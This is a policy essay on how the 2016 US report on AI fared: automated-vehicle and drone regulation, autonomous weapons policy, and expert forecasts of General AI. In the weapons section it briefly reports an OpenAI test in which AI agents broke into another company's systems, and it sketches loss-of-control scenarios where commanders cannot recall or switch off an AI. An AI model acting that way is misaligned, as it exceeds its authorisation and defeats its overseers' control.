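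A fleet can have a low injury rate and still make mistakes like these. A car that fails to stop for a school bus usually hits nobody, so the mistake rarely affects injury statistics until a child is hit. Every car runs the same software, so a flaw affects the whole fleet, though a single update can also fix it. Regulators who wait for injuries will miss some of these faults, so they have good reason to test how the cars drive.

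### The evolving framework

In Recommendation 9, the Council asked the Department of Transportation to "continue to develop an evolving framework" for the safe integration of automated vehicles, including new designs. The recommendation set no deadline and named no standard, so almost any activity would satisfy it. Federal rules on how well an automated car must drive would be a better sign of progress, but as of December 2026 the United States has none.

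Congress first tried to legislate in 2017, when the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act. It would have made safety assessments compulsory and raised the number of exempted vehicles a manufacturer could sell each year from 2,500 to as many as 100,000. A companion bill stalled in the Senate, where some members thought its safety protections were too weak, and both bills expired when that Congress ended.

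A new SELF DRIVE Act has run into similar trouble. The bill would set federal safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). It cleared a subcommittee on 10 February by 12 votes to 11 (The Lobby News, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*). Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it, though she still expected the parties to agree eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

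Much of the dispute is about whether states should set their own rules. Manufacturers want one national set because a car that is legal in Texas may need different permission in California, and they cannot easily redesign its software for each state. But California's response to Cruise shows the kind of safeguard the country might lose if Congress overrode state powers before NHTSA had equivalent ones. The case for national rules would be much stronger if they included a test of driving ability and a regulator could suspend a fleet quickly.

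Legislation for driverless trucks got a little further. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes part of a large transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee approved by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. Manufacturers would have to present a "safety case", a documented argument that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. This would turn the 2016 request into a legal duty, at least for trucks. A person would have to be on board any automated vehicle that mainly carried children or that carried hazardous materials requiring warning placards. Remote drivers would need the proper licences and have to work in the United States.

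The day before, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce had approved a motor vehicle bill by 48 votes to 1 (*E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026). The bill won such broad support partly because it left out major provisions on automated driving. Neither vote produced a law, and Congress instead extended the existing transport law until 11 December (Wilson, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*, 2026). The full House never debated the BUILD America 250 Act, and in November Davis thought it unlikely to do so before the new Congress (*Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, 2026). A narrower bill from July would set procedures for driverless cars that meet emergency crews (Maxwell, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, 2026).

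NHTSA has done more with the powers it already had. In 2020, it exempted Nuro's small delivery vehicle from requirements such as mirrors, which a vehicle without occupants doesn't need. In 2022, it rewrote its crash-protection standards to fit vehicles without manual controls. In April 2025, it extended an exemption programme to vehicles made in the United States (Mayer Brown, 2025). In June 2026, the government proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built only to drive themselves, which would help Tesla and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*).

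This is a sensible but partial step, and it follows the Council's advice to adapt rules that serve no purpose in a new product. A brake pedal protects nobody if there is no driver to press it, and the car must still stop within the required distance. But writing a test of good driving is harder than removing old requirements, and NHTSA has been slower to do it. According to the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules, NHTSA will seek public comment on how to assess automated driving with objective and repeatable tests. Claims Journal reports that officials hope to finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, more than 12 years after the Council made its recommendation.

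### Britain's different order

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, before it had many driverless cars. Under the Act, a vehicle needs government authorisation before it may legally drive itself, which is close to the advance approval that NHTSA suggested in 2016 but never obtained. The Act also requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

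That is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk and reckless drivers. It is also harder to show statistically. If careful drivers caused half as many deaths per mile as average, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as they are. British regulators will therefore have to rely heavily on other evidence, such as simulations, track tests and less serious incidents.

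The Act makes a company responsible for the driving. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information commits a crime, and senior managers can be liable too. Cruise's executives would probably have faced greater legal risk for the company's omission under such a law.

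Most of the Act depends on detailed regulations that ministers must still write. The government aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, and said in 2025 that it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026. Britain has settled questions of responsibility that Congress has left open since 2017, but American regulators have far more experience with driverless cars on real roads.

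### Whether superintelligence made a difference

None of the four recommendations depended on a view about superintelligence. The Council treated driving as a combination of Narrow AI tasks, and its reasons for wanting experts, crash data and flexible rules would apply even if General AI were impossible. Disputes over state powers, jobs, liability and the quality of safety evidence later delayed federal law, and a legislator's view of superintelligence would not have determined their position on any of them.

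This is what we would expect if the same-policy claim is right, but cars are an easy case for it. A badly designed car can kill several people before anyone understands the fault, and then the regulator can recall the other cars that have it. The Council's method of widening permission as evidence accumulates depends on being able to correct mistakes after they cause harm.

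## What did it recommend for drones and autonomous weapons, and what came of it?

The National Science and Technology Council recommended the same gradual method for civil drones as for cars, and over the next decade aviation officials largely followed it, though slowly. The Council also wanted an automated air traffic system, which the United States has barely begun to build. It asked for a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons, whose mistakes may be impossible to correct. The Obama administration left office three months later without publishing one.

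### The drone rules of 2016

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft, put its first general rule for small commercial drones into force on 29 August 2016, six weeks before the National Science and Technology Council's report. Until then, businesses had needed individual permission to fly. Under the new rule, Part 107, a licensed operator could fly a drone of less than 55 pounds by day, at 400 feet or lower and within the operator's sight, but not over people. The Council expected later rules to relax these limits as evidence showed how to do so safely.

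The FAA forbids a kind of flight until it decides to allow it, so a company that wants to do more has to provide evidence first. This gave aviation officials an advantage over NHTSA, which generally has to wait for a defect to appear.

The FAA had designated six test sites for drones and given blanket authorisation for flights there. Some of the work at these sites extended NASA's research on managing large numbers of drones that fly low and out of their operators' sight. Fully autonomous flight was further off, and the FAA had not announced a clear path to a rule that would allow it.

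### The forecast of 600,000 drones

The Council repeated an FAA estimate that more than 600,000 drones would be registered for commercial use by August 2017. In early September, the FAA (2017) counted just over 80,000 commercial and government drones registered since Part 107 took effect. The Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drone Registrations* gives a total of 106,739 on 31 October, less than a fifth of the estimate.

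The Council may have confused two quantities. Defense Daily's *FAA Forecasts More Than 400 Percent Growth In Small UAS Sales* gives 600,000 as the FAA's forecast of commercial drone sales in 2016. But the estimate would still be wrong, because every commercial drone needs its own registration, and later FAA figures quoted by Unmanned Airspace put the 2016 commercial fleet at only 42,000.

In 2017, the FAA predicted that as many as 1.6 million small drones could be in commercial operation by 2021. At the end of 2025, it counted 424,516 with an active registration. A total of 1,074,451 had been registered since the system began, but that includes lapsed registrations. The agency's central forecast for 2030 is 540,845, still below the 1.6 million it had thought possible by 2021. The active count also overstates commercial use, since 27% of registered commercial operators surveyed had flown only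 for recreation in 2025 and 8% had not flown at all.

One likely reason for the shortfall is that operators had to keep their drones in sight, which ruled out much of the delivery and inspection work forecasters had hoped for. The FAA had written that rule itself, yet it still misjudged the market by a wide margin when forecasting less than 18 months ahead. That error is one more reason to be cautious about the Council's 20-year forecast for General AI.

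### Flight over people and remote identification

Recommendation 9 asked for an "evolving framework" for automated vehicles and drones. In *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, the FAA describes its work similarly, as a "phased, incremental approach". From 2017 to 2020, the agency ran a pilot programme to test drone operations in ordinary airspace.

In 2021 the FAA then relaxed two of the 2016 limits. It amended Part 107 to allow certain flights over people, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains, and flights at night with suitable lights and training. Whether a drone may fly over people depends largely on how badly it would hurt someone if it fell. Drones weighing up to 0.55 pounds qualify if they have no exposed blades that could cut skin. A heavier drone qualifies if it would do no more harm than a rigid object that transfers 11 foot-pounds of energy on impact,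 about as much as a one-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres. Drones that could transfer up to 25 foot-pounds face tighter limits and may not fly over open-air crowds.

This limit is a good example of the rules the Council wanted. A manufacturer can meet it with a lighter frame, a softer shell or a parachute, and officials do not need to choose among them or know whether a person or a machine is steering.

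The FAA also requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location during flight, a rule it has fully enforced since March 2024. Police can use the signal to identify a drone hovering over a stadium. Drones without the equipment may fly only in areas the FAA has set aside for them.

But the FAA still knows little about how much drones fly. Drone operators, unlike airlines, don't have to report their activity, so the agency estimates it from an annual survey. It sent 321,696 invitations for 2025, and about 22% of recipients answered. Without a reliable count of flights, officials cannot calculate an accident rate with much confidence. The Council had warned in 2016 that new drone operators might lack the reporting habits of traditional aviation.

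### Flying out of sight

After a disaster, the area that needs inspection can stretch for dozens of miles, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. To fly a drone out of sight, an operator needs a waiver or exemption from the FAA and must show how the drone will avoid other aircraft. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the FAA had approved more than 1,000 such waivers by December 2025.

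On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed a new rule, Part 108, to replace case-by-case permission. It would cover uses such as delivering packages, farming and inspecting infrastructure, but not carrying passengers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* adds that drones would have to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from designated sites with controlled access. The proposal is also the closest the FAA has come to the path towards autonomous flight that was missing in 2016, because the drone would largely fly itself while a person supervised it and intervened through simple commands.

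The most disputed part of the proposal is its right-of-way rule. Part 107 requires a drone to yield to every other aircraft, but the proposal would make many crewed aircraft yield to a Part 108 drone if they did not broadcast their position electronically. This would not apply near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas.

The FAA's reason has to do with how drones detect aircraft. Many planes carry a transmitter that broadcasts their GPS position, height and speed at least once a second, through a system called ADS-B. A drone operator with a receiver can see them coming and steer away. But some gliders, balloons, crop dusters and helicopters don't have to carry a transmitter. Cameras, microphones and ground radar can find some of these, but people in the drone industry told GAO that these methods work less well than ADS-B, and extra equipment makes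 a drone heavier. A delivery network would be much easier to run if every aircraft broadcast its position.

Pilots can object that the rule would require them to avoid drones they can hardly see. A crop duster pilot flying at 100 knots who first spots a small drone 300 metres ahead has about six seconds to recognise it and turn. The pilot would have to either buy a transmitter or rely on those six seconds. This objection is strong while broadcasting remains optional. It would be much weaker if cheap, portable transmitters became common, though someone would have to pay for them.

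This dispute helps explain the delay. Congress had given the FAA until September 2024 to publish the proposal, but the agency published it 11 months late. The FAA also missed the 1 February 2026 deadline that an executive order set for the final rule, according to DroneXL (2026). The deadline in law is 7 December 2026. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July.

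### Managing the traffic

In Recommendation 8, the Council called for investment in an advanced, automated air traffic management system that could grow with demand and "fully accommodate autonomous and piloted aircraft alike". It doubted that the existing system could handle the expected traffic, partly because that system relied on people talking to one another by radio. The Council put the cost of American flight delays in 2007 at 31.2 billion dollars.

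The FAA is working with industry and other agencies to develop a separate traffic system for drones. The FAA would set the rules, and operators would coordinate their flights through private companies that supply traffic services. If two delivery firms' routes crossed, their computers could resolve the conflict without an air traffic controller. Companies and federal agencies have tested such services around Dallas and Fort Worth.

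The harder remaining problem is how drones and crewed aircraft can share airspace. The FAA wants a new technology that lets them exchange messages. Drones generally cannot broadcast on ADS-B, because there may soon be enough of them to overload its frequencies. GAO found that the FAA had no specific plan for achieving this exchange, with no technical milestones or clear division of work between government and industry. The Department of Transportation agreed to produce a plan.

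Ordinary air traffic control is further behind. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026), published in September, describes a two-phase attempt to replace it. Congress has provided 12.5 billion dollars, mostly for the first phase, which covers radios, radar, weather equipment and training and is due to finish by December 2028. By May 2026, the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper lines with fibre-optic cable. The second phase includes new automation to track aircraft and optimise traffic, the part closest to Recommendation 8. The FAA expects this phase to need another 10.2 billion dollars and has set no start or finish date.

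Moving too fast has also caused problems. The FAA was running the first phase from 11,389 separate project schedules and had no master schedule to stop several teams from arriving at the same control centre at once. *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that in the months before a technical failure forced airlines to cancel thousands of flights, people had warned the agency it was moving too fast.

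The FAA has meanwhile added AI to the old system. Its SMART tool combines 200 streams of data to recommend how to manage airspace and schedule flights, according to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that by November 2026 SMART covered all 22 centres that handle aircraft between airports, although members of Congress had raised concerns about testing and oversight. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, put the cost of the FAA's AI effort at 875 million dollars and quoted critics who thought it would not solve the bigger problems. SMART may reduce delays, but it only advises the people who still run the traffic, which is far from the system the Council described.

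### Remotely piloted and autonomous weapons

The Council discussed weapons in less than two pages near the end of the report. It insisted on distinguishing remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous weapons, which some governments had blurred together in international talks. A pilot in another location controls a remotely piloted aircraft directly, as if on board, while an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further action by a person. Human Rights Watch and DeepMind had both raised autonomous weapons in their comments to the White House.

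The distinction is sound but becomes less clear when software suggests the targets. If a program proposes 100 targets an hour and one officer must approve each one, the officer has 36 seconds per decision. The officer still formally controls the weapon, but that may be too little time for the control to be useful.

The Defense Department already had a policy, Directive 3000.09 of November 2012, which permitted autonomous weapons without encouraging them. Senior officials had to review and approve any system that could select and engage targets with lethal force, both before formal development began and before the armed forces received it. The department also had to test these systems rigorously and train the people who used them. Some defensive systems, such as a ship's automatic guns against incoming missiles, did not need this review if a person supervised them.

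The Council judged weapons by whether they complied with international humanitarian law. Under that law, forces may attack only military targets (distinction) and may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality). Some countries preferred to judge weapons by whether people kept "meaningful human control", but the Council objected that nobody had defined the term.

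The directive applied only to the Defense Department, so in Recommendation 23 the Council asked the government to finish "a single, government-wide policy" on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, consistent with humanitarian law. The Council did not say what the policy should allow, which officials were still discussing among themselves.

### Two meanings of "autonomy"

Three months later, the JASON advisers tried to separate such weapons from the fear of superintelligence by distinguishing two meanings of "autonomy" in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). An autonomous machine in the everyday military sense responds to its sensors by following a set of rules, which may be complex, while one in the sense that matters for General AI would set its own goals.

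One of JASON's examples was the SGR-A1, a South Korean robot sentry for the border with North Korea. It can ask a person for a spoken password and, if the answer is wrong, fire rubber bullets or live ammunition, but it does not decide what to guard or whom to regard as an enemy. JASON thought that such weapons were "not even a small step" towards machines with their own goals, and that the Pentagon confused the public by calling them autonomous. None of the main elements of the Pentagon's AI plans at the time depended on advances in General AI.

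JASON was right about the sentry, but its two meanings leave out a machine that pursues a goal set by people in ways they did not foresee. The robot vacuum cleaner that Russell and colleagues describe has no goal of its own, but it still defeats its owner's purpose. The two meanings also leave out the AI agents of 2026, which choose the steps for a task that a person sets. In the OpenAI test that Rough describes, those steps included breaking into another company's systems. A weapon that could choose its own steps in this way could escape its commander's control without having a will of its own.

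JASON also warned that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, was weak on reliability and could fail in ways engineers did not yet understand, which is a reason to worry about weapons that only follow instructions.

### The directive after 2016

The Defense Department revised Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 but kept its main structure. Commanders and operators must still be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must still approve most new autonomous weapons twice. The revision added the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI and created a working group to help officials with the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

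The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. An operator could exercise judgement by choosing the area, time and type of target, and then let the weapon find targets by itself. This flexibility is useful because no one can approve the interception of 50 missiles one by one. But "appropriate" is hardly more precise than "meaningful", the word the Council had complained about.

In August 2023, the department announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. A review designed for a few expensive weapons can become a formality if the number of systems rises quickly and their software changes every few weeks.

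No administration has replaced the directive with the single policy that Recommendation 23 described. The nearest equivalent was a framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024, which covered national security agencies' use of AI generally but did not set common rules for autonomous weapons. Among other things, it barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

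### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In December 2016, two months after the Council's report, they set up a formal group of experts, which first met in November 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

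The group works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Under its later drafts, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that they could not use without breaking humanitarian law, and would regulate the others, for example by limiting the types of target and the area and duration of an attack. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to begin negotiating on.

Support outside the group has been much wider. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution that arranged further talks in New York, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The United States supported that resolution but opposed a similar one in committee in November 2025. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. The expert group scheduled its last session before the convention's Review Conference for 31 August to 4 September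 2026. No treaty limiting autonomous weapons was in force in December.

These votes show how many countries want rules, but they are weak evidence that rules would work. The countries with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose from a ban, and inspectors would find it hard to verify compliance. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look the same from outside, and a software update could turn one into the other.

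### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Frontier AI entered this debate through a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions beyond what the law requires, then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems.

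In February 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. He did not rule out such weapons permanently, accepting that they might one day be important for national defence. His objection resembled JASON's warning about reliability more than a fear of superintelligence.

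The Pentagon's argument also has some merit. An elected government, unlike a private supplier, is accountable for how it fights. If a company could decide which lawful missions its product might support, officers could not be sure the software would work when they needed it. But a supplier that knows its product is unreliable has good reason to say so, and a buyer that disagrees can usually switch suppliers without penalising the company.

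The courts have split. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the main designation by two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

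The judges ruled on the government's powers over a supplier and on the company's right to speak, but neither decision settled whether the military may let a general-purpose model choose targets. A single policy like the one the Council requested could have settled that question before it became a contract dispute.

### Where weapons policy meets loss of control

Among near-term policy issues, autonomous weapons are closer to the fear of losing control than cars or civil drones are. A missile that hits a hospital can't be recalled afterward the way NHTSA can recall a car after a crash. Two opposing autonomous forces could also react to each other faster than their commanders could intervene, as trading programs did in the Flash Crash, and no authority over both armies could halt them as an exchange can halt trading.

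Some safeguards would be worth having even if General AI were impossible, including thorough testing, a person with time to judge, and a reliable way to call off an attack. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which did not require them to agree on a date for General AI.

But the Council's legal test does not address every concern about loss of control. Suppose an AI system planned a campaign in which every attack respected distinction and proportionality, but officers no longer understood its plans and could not safely switch it off. Each strike could still pass the test. Someone who feared only unreliable weapons might accept the system after enough successful trials, while someone who feared loss of control would worry that its success would lead commanders to depend on it even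 more. Anyone writing the policy in Recommendation 23 would have to choose between these views, at least for general-purpose models, and humanitarian law alone would not settle the choice.

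## Has the forecast that General AI was decades away held up?

The forecast now looks much too confident, although it runs until October 2036 and has not been proved wrong. AI has passed two of the three kinds of milestone that the National Science and Technology Council described, both within about five years of the report. The head of one leading laboratory expects General AI before 2030, and the president of another thinks it is already here. Expert panels still give much later dates, mostly for demanding definitions of General AI.

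### What would count as a miss

In the cover letter of the 2016 report, Holdren and Smith called General AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 12 October 2036. If "for at least decades" in the main text means at least two decades, both forecasts cover the period up to that date.

The forecast would most clearly have failed if General AI arrived before then. Even that would not strictly refute it, since events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but it would be good evidence that the estimated probability was too low. If General AI came in 2037 instead, the forecast would be correct, but that would be little comfort to a government that had relied on it.

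To meet the definition of General AI, a machine would not need to do physical work, but it would need to do all kinds of cognitive work, not just excel at mathematics.

### Whether General AI has already arrived

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "I think we're there," according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, and Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" at the same briefing, and concludes that it has become a marketing term. Brockman's announcement is too vague to settle whether the Council was wrong.

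The systems' abilities are better evidence. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven for 167 years. In the same period, a 16-year-old using AI on a laptop settled several smaller conjectures. But people still chose the problems, supplied the first strategies and worked out what the results meant.

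Those are cognitive tasks too, so AI still seems to fall short of the Council's definition of General AI. It is hard to tell how much of this shortfall is a lack of ability, since people may also set the agenda by choice. Either way, the gap is far smaller than the "broad chasm" the Council described in 2016.

### The three kinds of milestone

Researchers had told the Council about three kinds of progress that might show General AI was approaching.

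| Kind of milestone | The Council's example | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| One system handles broad, loosely structured tasks | A robot that does all routine housecleaning as well as a person | Largely met for work on a computer by 2026, but apparently not for housework |
| One method replaces several | None | Met between 2017 and about 2021 |
| A system transfers what it learned in one task to others | A program trained on English to Spanish quickly learns Chinese to French, or Russian poetry | Met between late 2016 and about 2020 |

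Transfer learning came first. In November 2016, a month after the report, Google researchers described a system that could translate between two languages without having seen examples of that pairing. It could translate Portuguese into Spanish, for instance, after learning from Portuguese–English and English–Spanish texts. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned mainly by predicting the next word in a text, could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples of each task.

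The single method was the transformer, a neural network design that other Google researchers published in June 2017. It lets a network relate every part of an input to every other part and learn which connections matter. The researchers built it for translation, but within about four years engineers were also using it for images, speech, computer code and the shapes of proteins, which had each previously had their own methods.

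Five months before the transformer appeared, JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in General AI. The group thought the breakthroughs of the time might affect General AI only modestly, and that deep learning would become one building block in more complicated systems. It was partly right about the building block, because today's agents also use software tools and other training methods, but a deep network is still at their centre.

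The evidence on broad tasks is mixed. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI says Astra can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. These tasks closely resemble the wide range of loosely structured work the researchers had in mind, but OpenAI chose the examples, and Fried cautions that Astra might still make critical errors in real use.

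The housecleaning robot has been slower to arrive. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though the robots made mistakes. No robot appears to have matched a person at the full range of housework. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could clean a bathroom unsupervised, an order that few people expected in 2016. The lack of a housecleaning robot is only weak evidence about General AI, because much of what makes housework hard for machines is physical.

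The Council wanted these milestones as early warnings, though none of them proves that General AI is near. By about 2021, a government that followed the Council's method would have had reason to forecast an earlier arrival.

It is unclear whether anyone in government was tracking progress toward General AI. The Council's subcommittee does not appear to have published any report on milestones under Recommendation 10. It may have given private briefings, since the Council asked it only to "consider" informing the public. A November 2019 progress report on federal AI research described what agencies had funded since 2016 but did not assess how close General AI was.

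### What the Council's own survey found

The National Science and Technology Council also recommended surveying experts repeatedly to see how their judgement changed. The survey it cited was already three years old. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups in 2012 and 2013, which received 170 responses to about 550 invitations. The Council correctly reported that half of the respondents saw at least an even chance of General AI by 2040, but the rest of its summary was imprecise.

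The Council wrote that 80% believed human-level General AI would come eventually, a figure that does not appear in the paper. The Council may have subtracted from 100% either the 17.8% who thought that no research method would ever contribute, or the 16.5% who answered "never" when asked by what year they would be 90% confident of its arrival. But someone who will never be 90% confident may still think it likely. Only 4.1% answered "never" for a 50% chance, so the Council probably understated how many expected General AI.

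It also described the respondents as AI researchers, although they included 20 philosophers and 14 psychologists or cognitive scientists. The largest group, 72 people, had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford and tended to expect it sooner. Of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 responded, with a median date of 2050.

The most serious omission in the Council's report is that it gives these experts' predictions of when human-level machines would arrive but not their estimates of the danger. On average, respondents gave a 31% chance that such machines would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity, including 18% for an existential catastrophe. The most-cited authors were less worried, at 21% and 8%.

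The 20-year forecast can also be compared with the most-cited authors' median dates, which were 2024 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance. A straight line between the two gives about a 28% chance by 2036, while the Council's "very unlikely" suggests 10% at most. These authors will have given General AI nearly three times the chance that the Council did if it arrives by then, but the Council's forecast will have been only modestly better if it does not, with 90% against compared with their 72%. Part of the difference comes from the survey's easier standard.

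### Later surveys and the laboratories' dates

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey by Katja Grace's research group AI Impacts, asked researchers about a harder milestone, when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast of the 352 who responded, 21% of those invited, gave an even chance by 2061. That date hardly changed when the group repeated the question in 2022, but it moved up to 2047 in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release.

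These dates depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time. Yet in 2023 respondents gave full automation an even chance of arriving by 2116, 69 years later than their date for all tasks, so at least one of those answers must be badly wrong.

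The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked that spring when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed. The system would have to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human professionals, and outperform nine out of ten of them in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks. Assuming the panel agrees before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests.

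AI lab leaders give much earlier dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects AGI in two to three years. Earlier in 2026, he expected it in three to five (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
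| AI Impacts, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050 |
| Its superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Everything the human mind can do cognitively | 2028 or 2029 |
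| Brockman, September 2026 | Be generally smarter than humans | Already here |

Looser definitions may explain Brockman's answer but not Hassabis's. He has proposed testing for AGI by asking whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity, a test most physics professors would fail. Hassabis and the panel both set a high standard and differ mainly over how fast AI will improve.

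The panel's answers are the best current support for the Council's forecast. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such AI would arrive this century and, if it did, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and somewhat less by October 2036, which is still "unlikely" but no longer "very unlikely".

### Whose forecasts have been better

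The panel's short-term forecasts were soon outdated. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. The experts did not expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks until 2030.

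*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had done somewhat better. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18. Todd had himself argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he was assessing a debate in which he had already taken a position. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found less underestimation. Its median forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate, though the forecasters were largely people who already expected rapid progress.

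A good record over 18 months does not guarantee a good forecast for the next ten years, and people who follow AI closely keep revising their views in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that in 2023 and 2024 individual forecasters mostly moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they mostly moved them later. Everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. A policy based on one year's forecasts would have had to change twice over this period.

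Even so, the laboratory leaders' forecasts deserve more weight than their commercial interest might suggest. They see unreleased models first, and their errors so far have been small. If Hassabis's forecast is too early by the same proportion as the worst forecast in Todd's review, AGI would arrive in six to nine years, between 2032 and 2035, which is still before the Council's period ends.

### Did the Council rely on a selected consensus?

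Bill Hibbard, who had asked the White House for transparency about advanced AI, thought the Council had played the subject down. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (Hibbard, 2016), he complained that the Council had compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing rather than to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that officials knew this and wanted to avoid alarming people. He thought this was why they had not recommended that the public have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system.

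Hibbard had no evidence about the officials' motives. His main argument was that minds have a physical basis, so engineers will eventually build better ones. This is a reason to think General AI is possible, but it doesn't indicate when, so the Council could have accepted the argument without changing its 20-year forecast.

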